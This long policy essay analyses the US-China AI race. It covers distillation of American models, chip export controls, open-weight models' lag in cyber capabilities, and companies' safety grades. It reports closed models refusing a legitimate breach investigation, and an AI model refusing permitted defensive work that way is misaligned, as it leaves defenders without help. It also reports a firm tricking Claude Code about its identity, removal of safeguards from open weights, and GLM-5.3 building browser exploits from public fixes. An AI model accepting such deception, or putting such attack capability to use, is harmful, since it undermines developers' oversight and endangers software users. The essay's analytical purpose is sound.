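The number of exchanges shows that distillation is common, but not how much Chinese developers gain from it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

On a Stanford podcast, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it would probably be closer to 18 without distillation (Freeman Spogli Institute, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*). Earlier in July 2026, Chhabra had said "a year to 18 months" (quoted in Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

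Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim. It competes with cheap Chinese models, and it was urging Congress and the administration to tighten export controls when Chhabra made the claim. Anthropic also has better data than outsiders on who queries its models, but those data cannot show how well Chinese models would have done without its models' answers.

Scores on Epoch's index offer a rough check on Chhabra's figure. If the lead had been 18 months in July 2026, the best Chinese model would have matched OpenAI's o1, the best American model of January 2025. DeepSeek's R1 had already come within about three points of o1 that month. Chhabra's figure therefore implies that Chinese developers would have gained only about three points in the next year and a half without distillation. They actually gained about 16, so distillation would have to explain about four-fifths of their progress.

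A lead of 12 months would instead put them level with o3, and distillation would explain about half, which is easier to believe. The higher figure would be more plausible if R1 itself relied heavily on distillation, as the US agencies allege, or if Anthropic was measuring from models it had not yet released.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up for it by being more efficient, and treats distillation as their best hope. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97.3% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters fell much further behind, scoring 34% on difficult science questions, compared with 72% for R1.

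Results on single benchmarks can exaggerate the benefit of distillation, so the essay also considers broader evidence, including Olmo 3. This open model beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, partly through distillation. The essay tentatively concludes that distillation can cut compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also needs little data. About four billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

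The faster the frontier is moving, the fewer months that saving represents. Suppose that larger budgets and better methods together multiply the leaders' effective compute by ten each year, which is only a round number. A threefold saving then equals a little under six months of progress, and a sixfold saving a little over nine. Adding this to a six-month lag gives a lead of 12 to 15 months without distillation. Both checks are crude, but both fit Chhabra's lower figure better than the higher one.

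Sasha Baker, who holds the equivalent post at OpenAI, was more cautious on the same podcast. Baker said China has many very talented researchers and would have very capable models even without distillation, though it "does give them a leg up".

### Published methods, theft and borrowed tools

Rivals also learn from what the leaders publish, from researchers who change jobs, and from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

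A company that knows how a rival built its model still has a lot of work to do to match it. Even if it learned every secret of a new model on release day, it would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving its models in the meantime. Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what works.

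American companies also read Chinese papers and can study Chinese open-weight models, so they would lose something too if Chinese developers slowed down. But most of the largest advances, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. If both companies stopped advancing, Chinese developers would have to find the next such advance themselves, with less compute for experiments.

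A rival that steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once and needs only chips to run it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or research secrets, or through distillation. Citing a 2024 RAND report, Parrack adds that frontier companies are not on track to secure themselves against a state and would probably need help.

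Unlike the other channels, theft of a model's weights would erase a lead all at once, whether the lead was six months or 18. Moving faster would not prevent this, and the thief would get a better model. The agencies' September advisory is about collecting models' answers, not stealing weights, so the risk of theft is a reason to distrust any lead but does not explain the present lag.

Chinese companies also use American models as research tools. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write, analyse and improve its own software, and tried to trick the agent into believing it was a MiniMax product. Recursive self-improvement could make this more important, because a company that rents the leader's best model also gets some of the leader's research speed.

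A pause would not end this kind of help immediately. Claude Code would work as well as before, unless Anthropic found a way to keep Chinese users out, and published papers would still be available. But rivals would stop getting better tools and newer methods from the leaders.

### The compute gap

Chhabra said that developers who copy a model through distillation still need compute. He noted that the developers of Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 had trouble meeting demand after the models were released.

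By Parrack's figures, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models, which effectively assumes that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute. Some gaps between companies are much wider. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI.

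Individual data centers show the same imbalance. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, from November 2026, Epoch estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The obstacle is chips, not electricity. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones use more energy for the same work. Chhabra said that China is adding seven or eight times as much energy as the United States.

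Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall with American chips. They bought some legally and got others through smugglers. Colin Kahl, the podcast's host, mentioned reports that developers had trained models on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips in illicit data centres. Chinese companies have also rented chips in places such as Malaysia. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that US law restricted selling advanced chips to China but did not clearly cover renting out the same chips through the cloud.

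Chinese AI developers depend on Nvidia and American export policy, not on the pace of Anthropic or OpenAI. If the leading AI companies stopped training new models, chips would keep arriving in China. A plan to slow down that counts on China's shortage of compute therefore relies on officials to maintain that shortage.

It also relies on Huawei not catching up. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). This means DeepSeek can serve customers on Huawei's chips and save its Nvidia chips for training. It doesn't show that China can build frontier models without Nvidia, because running a finished model is easier than training a new one.

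### Export controls at the end of 2026

The US government has both tightened and loosened its export controls. It imposed the first broad limits on AI chips in October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The government loosened the controls further on 13 January 2026, when it began to consider exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the best, case by case instead of presuming refusal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as trading "strict exclusion for managed access".

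Policy swung back in November, for reasons that had little to do with AI safety. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes what happened. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Within a week, leaks revealed a relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed. The Singapore company was already under investigation for allegedly supplying Chinese customers with American compute. Reports also described Alice Huang as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, though Trump's technology advisers Elon Musk and David Sacks doubted this. Jensen Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board.

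The scandal also set the Treasury and Commerce departments against each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he could see both sides. The Commerce Department finally blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November.

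By then the government had closed the rental loophole, at least on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced a new rule in mid-November. In its announcement, BIS (2026) noted, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out what changed on 19 November:

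- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data centre is. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- Data centres that already provide this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips.
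- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
- Foreign factories have fewer ways to make advanced chips for Chinese designers.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, including its export category for model weights.

It is uncertain whether the controls will stay this tight. Two days after the announcement became public, Trump flew to Shenzhen for his third meeting with Xi Jinping in a year. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), China threatened countermeasures over the rule, and it can restrict minerals that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium. The two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

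Rhodium modelled two directions the policy could take. In one, Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. In the other, the government enforces the new rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratios below compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies.

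| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows strongly | 2030, if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining and managed access | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

American policy accounts for most of the difference in 2027, but by 2030 Chinese production matters at least as much. Strict enforcement with strong Chinese production leaves the same five-to-one ratio as managed access with weak production.

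That coincidence matters for an argument made by Jensen Huang and others, that tighter controls only drive China to make its own chips sooner. If strict enforcement did turn weak growth in Chinese chip production into strong growth, it would bring no advantage by 2030, though it would have widened the gap in the years before. But Rhodium also observes that Beijing is trying to do without American chips of its own accord. To the extent that this drives Chinese production, output would grow under either policy, and strict enforcement would keep its advantage.

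Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two policies is more likely than either one. In any of these cases, the United States would keep more compute than China until at least 2030.

### Whether racing pulls the rival forward

Critics of the race rationale argue that if rivals learn from the leader, a leader who speeds up makes them faster too. Each new model gives rivals better answers to distil, a better tool to work with and proof that the next step is possible. On this view, the leader is partly creating the race it says it has to win. The title of a forum post about the essayist Gwern, *Gwern on creating your own AI race*, expresses the same charge.

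Suppose, in the copying model with the invented numbers used earlier, that the leader speeds up by half, from 14 points a year to 21. Eventually the rival also gains 21 points a year, and its lag has grown by only six weeks, from six months to seven and a half months. From then on, the rival reaches each dangerous level of capability sooner than it would have otherwise.

Whether that is a bad bargain depends on what the leader fears. A leader worried about the balance of power may care most about those six weeks, but one worried about what a rival could do with a model of a given strength, such as attack power grids or help make a pathogen, should care about when the rival gets it. Chhabra similarly said on the podcast that, even with a constant lead, distillation becomes a concern once models pass certain thresholds of absolute capability.

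The more Chinese companies' progress depends on distillation, the stronger Anthropic's case for export controls and for action against those companies. But the same dependence weakens the premise in Anthropic's own constitution that powerful AI is coming regardless, because it means that some of China's progress comes from Claude. Beijing's insistence on self-reliance, by contrast, strongly supports American advocates of racing, because it implies that China would keep advancing even if American labs slowed down.

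The reply to the critics is that China could get there alone, only later, because it has talented researchers, plenty of electricity and a growing domestic chip industry. The forum post quotes a commentator who found "quiet confidence" in China that national plans for data centres, chips and power would keep the country from falling far behind, even if it took years to develop the most advanced chip-making machines. Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the state is taking more interest in AGI. Chhabra thinks it very possible that China would be in the lead today without export controls.

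This reply is right that rivals would eventually build frontier AI, but the race rationale also depends on when. If a rival were certain not to get there until 2045, the leaders would have little reason to take risks to get there first. Epoch AI expects China's disadvantage in chips to keep the gap from narrowing much for the next two or three years, but is much less sure about the period after that. It adds that the gap could widen if companies with more compute can put more AI researchers to work.

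If the American lead would be about a year without distillation, then Chinese developers would have progressed since R1 at roughly half their actual speed without distillation. They would still have had published methods and American chips, so a rival working entirely alone would probably have been even slower. The premise that others will build powerful AI regardless is therefore true of China over a decade but overstated over the next few years. During a long American pause, Chinese developers would probably catch up by using what American companies had already released, then advance considerably more slowly until their own chips improved.

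The premise holds up much better for other American companies. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would still have their chips, researchers and models about as good as Claude. They might miss Anthropic's ideas, but they would hardly slow down, and Chinese developers could distil GPT and Gemini instead of Claude. A single company therefore has some grounds to say that its own restraint would change little, but that argument doesn't work for the American companies acting together or for a government that can bind them all.

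## What open-weight models do to the idea of keeping AI out of anyone's hands

Criminal gangs, terrorist cells and small hostile states don't need to train a frontier model if somebody publishes one. For them, the important lag is between the frontier and the best model available for download.

### What happens when a company releases weights

As long as a company keeps a model's weights, or trained parameters, on its own servers, every request goes through the company. It can watch for misuse, ban customers, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. People pass copies on and run them on private machines, where nobody can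 monitor them. They can also remove the safeguards, because the model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, which they can change.

Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most users have to rent chips or pay a hosting company. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The blog post *a year to fix security* describes GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model from Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai), as one that almost anyone with some savings could run day and night.

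### From Meta to Moonshot

In 2023, the best open-weight models came from Meta and were well behind the frontier. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". As Epoch AI recounts, Meta then became less committed to them. It reportedly discussed dropping the open release of its largest Llama 4 model, and early reports said its next generation would be closed, though it later promised open versions "eventually". Chinese companies mostly moved toward open releases after DeepSeek released R1. Baidu, for example, gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

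By December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Because the best open model is Chinese, an American ban on open releases would not deprive anyone of it.

Moonshot has practical reasons to give its models away. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that open weights could spread Moonshot's K3 model far beyond the company's own servers and help the company compete with American rivals. If so, American export controls may have encouraged open releases, because a company short of chips gains more when others host its model.

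Figures on the use of open models are incomplete. Fireworks, which hosts them, says it processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. SemiAnalysis noted in August 2026 that this was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume may well have grown by then. The most capable open models are not always the most popular. A month after its release, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% of the downloads of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, according to CAISI. Popularity matters for business and influence, but much less for misuse, because an attacker needs only one copy.

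### Denial and delay

"Keeping AI out of worse hands" can mean denial, where an actor never gets a certain ability, or delay, where the actor gets it later and everyone else uses the time to prepare.

Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, nobody can keep the model's abilities out of anyone's hands, because neither the developer nor any later law or treaty can recall the copies. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could limit powerful hacking abilities to benign actors.

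Developers might still be able to keep others from getting abilities that no open model has yet. But every developer near the frontier would have to withhold its weights and protect them from theft. That isn't impossible, since there are few such companies, but several of them are Chinese and deliberately publish their weights.

Keeping the most capable models closed can still delay misuse, even if open-weight models later catch up. If closed models reach some ability in April and open ones in October, then for six months most people can use it only through a company that can refuse them. That helps a hospital that criminals would otherwise have hacked in May, but if nobody prepares during those months, the same attacks come six months later.

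For a delay to do lasting good, defenders need access before attackers, enough time to finish their work, and protection that still works once the model is public. Software security meets these conditions fairly well, because a model that can find a flaw can also help fix it, and attackers can't use the flaw once everyone has the fix. Biology is harder, because vaccines and stockpiles of masks take a long time to make and have to reach many people. A six-month delay could be valuable for securing a web browser but nearly worthless for protecting people from an engineered pathogen.

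### How long defenders have

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity (Lee and Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate used a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Anthropic's Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models of October scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

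Zhipu had already published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so the same calculation on the release date would have given about five months. Defenders should plan around that shorter figure, since attackers could download the model from the first day.

AISI's own tests give similar results:

| Estimate | Open model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
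| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 4½ months |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. In July 2026, it warned that its shorter estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would also match the unusually large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that spring. By December, K3.1 Pro had roughly matched them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three simulated company networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On the second, which was harder to enter, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Each successful run by K3.1 Pro cost about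 $42. It refused none of the tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to remove.

Neither model could break into the third network, which had no known weaknesses. The simulations also had no human defenders, and ten attempts are too few to show a small difference between models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the third network in every run they completed, and AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. The lag between closed and open-weight models has stayed roughly the same since July, but the abilities that open-weight models gain after that lag have become much more dangerous.

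### What defenders did with the time

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in September, considered the defenders' head start over because GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. GLM-5.3 was still somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview by Epoch's scores, so the head start was probably between five and seven months.

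Firefox is the best-documented case of what early access can achieve. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed 22 security bugs in one release after using Claude Opus 4.6, then 271 vulnerabilities in a later release after using an early version of Mythos Preview (Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*). CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, which is roughly 14 times the usual monthly rate.

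Firefox also shows where the work falls short, because Mozilla publishes many fixes before they reach users, and an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw. In an offline experiment described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 did this by itself. For about $1,000 each, it built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, which has around 200 million users. The attacks let a web page read files on a visitor's computer. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, though Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that better prompting or a stronger model might change that.

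Each fix that defenders publish gives attackers clues about the flaw, so defenders who fix more flaws also need to deliver updates faster. Browser makers can probably do that, but many owners of phones and home routers rarely install updates.

Early access also helps only the defenders who have it. *a year to fix security* credits Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, with a lot of good, but notes that the companies behind them have since sold both as products. Zhipu lets open-source maintainers use a GLM model to scan their code for bugs, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Some defenders without early access may therefore get their first useful tool at the same time as attackers.

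### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

As Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro, the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Before releasing the model, Moonshot took the unusual precaution of removing both, while keeping the ordinary coding tasks.

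Moonshot then tested the effect of the cuts using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the earlier K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

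The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only a sixth of the improvement since K3. The score rose by about 48 points, compared with about 57 without the cuts. One reason may be that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it kept what K3 had already learned. Another may be that hacking draws on the same skills as good programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep and improve. Anyone with enough data and chips can also try to train the missing skills back in.

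Even so, Moonshot knowingly released a weaker model than it could have, and published the comparison that shows how little this achieved. That is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers don't care, though only from one company and about one danger. Zhipu was also somewhat cautious with GLM-5.3, though it left little time to repair software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model.

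The principle behind Moonshot's cuts matters more for the race rationale than the cuts themselves, because it is a policy of delaying the spread of hacking abilities, adopted by one of the companies that American developers say they have to stay ahead of. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and argues that such abilities should spread gradually.

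But the limit is relative. It rises whenever OpenAI, Google or Anthropic releases a more capable model, and it allows anything a public closed model could do three months earlier. When American companies speed up, Moonshot can publish more dangerous models without breaking its own rule.

### The case for openness

Open-weight models let users keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Open models can help defenders directly, too. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American closed models declined to help. The closed models' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including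 old systems that people rarely examine.

Some advocates go further and see concentrated control of AI as the worst outcome. Supporters of the race warn against a regime with a decisive lead, and these advocates think a handful of American companies, or a government that commands them, would be dangerous for the same reason. With that lead, they could raise prices, cut off a country, watch what users ask or take sides in an election. The advocates argue that nobody can monopolize a model that everyone can download. Zuckerberg made a version of this argument in a 2024 essay, although Meta's later retreat shows how much openness can depend on one company's plans.

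The usual reply is that giving everyone a dangerous ability doesn't protect people from those who misuse it. If a model could guide a small group through making a pathogen, giving the same model to a million well-meaning people would not stop that group. Publishing a model's weights also can't be undone, while a company that wrongly keeps a model closed can correct the mistake by publishing it later.

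Open weights also spread power less evenly than they seem to. How useful a model is depends on how many chips are available to run it, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries had identical models, the United States could still run several times as many copies. The companies that can train the next model would also keep their advantage. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worries instead that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". His worry is not surprising, because OpenAI would lose a great deal of money in such a world.

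Open weights therefore protect people well against being cut off or spied on by a provider, but only partly against domination by whoever has the most compute. For most models so far, the benefits of openness may well outweigh the harm. The argument for openness is much weaker for models that could help a few people kill a great many, because no gain in independence would make up for that. Several competing companies under enforceable rules, with access for vetted defenders, would address some of the fear of concentrated power without giving everyone every capability.

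### Whether a faster frontier helps

Faster frontier AI progress in the US can give defenders more time, but it can also give everyone a given ability sooner. The copying model from the previous section shows how the two effects compare.

Suppose an ability lies 14 points above today's closed frontier. Under the same invented numbers, an open developer is seven points behind, and the leader can speed up from 14 points a year to 21.

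| | Closed models reach the ability | Open models reach it | Time for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its pace | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Leader speeds up, open developer is independent | Month 8 | Month 18 | 10 months |
| Leader speeds up, open developer is dependent | Month 8 | Between months 14 and 15 | 6½ months |

Racing looks good for defenders if open developers are independent, because defenders get four more months and face the attack no sooner. But if they are dependent, defenders gain less than three weeks, and everyone gets the ability more than three months earlier.

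The record in cybersecurity looks more like the bottom row. Closed models made unusually large jumps in the spring of 2026, which should have lengthened the lag if open developers were advancing independently. Instead, K3.1 Pro caught up with the June frontier in about four and a half months. This does not prove that Moonshot depended on American models, since it had also greatly increased the computing power it used for the later stages of training. But given Chinese companies' use of distillation and Moonshot's relative limit, faster American progress has probably brought forward the date at which anyone can download a given hacking ability.

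Building first can still achieve something different against each of the three kinds of worse hands. An American lead can keep the newest systems from the Chinese government for some months, if nobody steals them, and the compute gap limits how widely China can use the systems it has. Other authoritarian governments may have no frontier developer of their own, but they can download Chinese models. Because of open release, a lead that might have denied these governments access only delays it by months, though they still need chips to run the models.

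Careless companies can build products on an open model without any of the original developer's checks. Faster progress at the frontier doesn't prevent this, and it gives those companies a more capable model to build on.

Malicious individuals and groups are the hardest to shut out. They don't need the newest model or many chips, and many of their targets will still be running old software when the next open model comes out. An American lead can delay their access to a particular ability, and the Firefox case shows that defenders can use a few months well. But permanently denying them that ability would require every developer able to publish a model that has it, including the Chinese ones, not to do so, and building faster in America does nothing to make that happen.

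## How safety practice compares between the leaders and their rivals

The case for racing assumes that rivals would handle powerful AI less carefully than the leaders do. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, so at least some Chinese developers take precautions. It is harder to tell whether those precautions match American ones, and that also depends on how careful the American leaders are in practice.

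### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside a company can observe how careful it is in general, but careful developers do several things that leave a record:

- They publish a risk framework, which sets out the dangers they look for, the test results that would worry them and what they would do about those results.
- They test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and ideally before their own staff use them widely.
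- They let outsiders run tests and publish the results.
- They report incidents.
- They protect unreleased weights from theft.
- They train models to refuse harmful requests, even when users try to trick the model into complying (jailbreaking).

The evidence about these practices comes in several forms, and all of them have gaps.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
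| Company documents | What a company has promised, and which tests it says it ran | Whether it keeps its promises, or what a silent company does in private |
| Independent grades | How companies compare on the same questions | Practices that companies keep secret |
| Laboratory tests of models | How one model behaves in one set-up | How the company trains, guards and uses its models |
| Incidents | Failures that really happened | Failures that nobody noticed or disclosed |

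Security against theft is the hardest practice to compare, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. It also means something different for a company that publishes its weights, since nobody needs to steal a model after its release.

### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whistleblower policies and safety benchmark scores, across six areas. It also sent all nine companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, on the US grade-point scale from F (0) to A (4). Each company's overall score is its average across the six areas.

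The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and chose the panel, so strict marking is unsurprising. But a general distrust of AI companies would lower every company's grades, not just those of Chinese ones. The panel included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The graders also received a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by American habits of disclosure.

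| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F |
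| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, which supports the claim that Chinese developers are less careful. But the American scores vary widely, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba.

The Chinese companies get their lowest grades for documentation and their highest for results. Zhipu and Alibaba got an F for risk assessment, where the three American leaders all got a C+. On current harms, which covers how a company's models do on safety tests and what harm its products have caused, Zhipu and Alibaba were one step below OpenAI and Google and well above Meta, which reviewers marked down over children's safety. That area also covers military contracts, so it isn't a pure measure of how safely the models behave.

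An F for risk assessment could mean that a company ran no tests or that it kept them private, and the institute admits that it often can't tell which. Digitimes cites a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Digitimes also says Chinese companies might stay silent because the authorities are wary of AI risks and bad news could hurt market confidence. American companies have the opposite incentive, according to Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, because publishing risk assessments helps them raise money.

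Secret tests are better than none, but they can't reassure a foreign government or a competitor. An American company deciding whether it can risk slowing down has to rely on what it can see.

The reviewers thought Zhipu's and Alibaba's grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. This distinction matters less for the case for racing than it does for a grade. A company that tests its models because the law requires it may be as safe as one that does so out of conviction, as long as the law covers the right dangers and someone enforces it.

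The leaders' own grades are poor too. No company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause real harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished their tests only "after some period of broad internal use". On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, the best grade was a D+. The six companies below the top three all got an F.

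The index shows that companies differ clearly in how well they test for and document familiar dangers. They differ much less in their ability to control a far more capable system, because nobody has a convincing plan for that.

### What Chinese companies promised, and what they have done

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries, including China, pledged to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. That December, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw this as a sign of a "surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers that frontier models need safeguards.

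China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical of that consensus. It argues that the Communist Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This is some reason to doubt good safety results reported by Chinese companies, because official tests include "content safety", and a model could score well on that by censoring itself. The objection applies much less to tests of whether a model helps with hacking or pathogens, because both governments have reason to prevent such help.

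Chinese companies were slow to act on their pledges. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy everywhere. Chinese companies had renewed the domestic pledge that summer with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not join them. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory did more. It worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, to publish a risk framework and the results of the laboratory's own evaluations.

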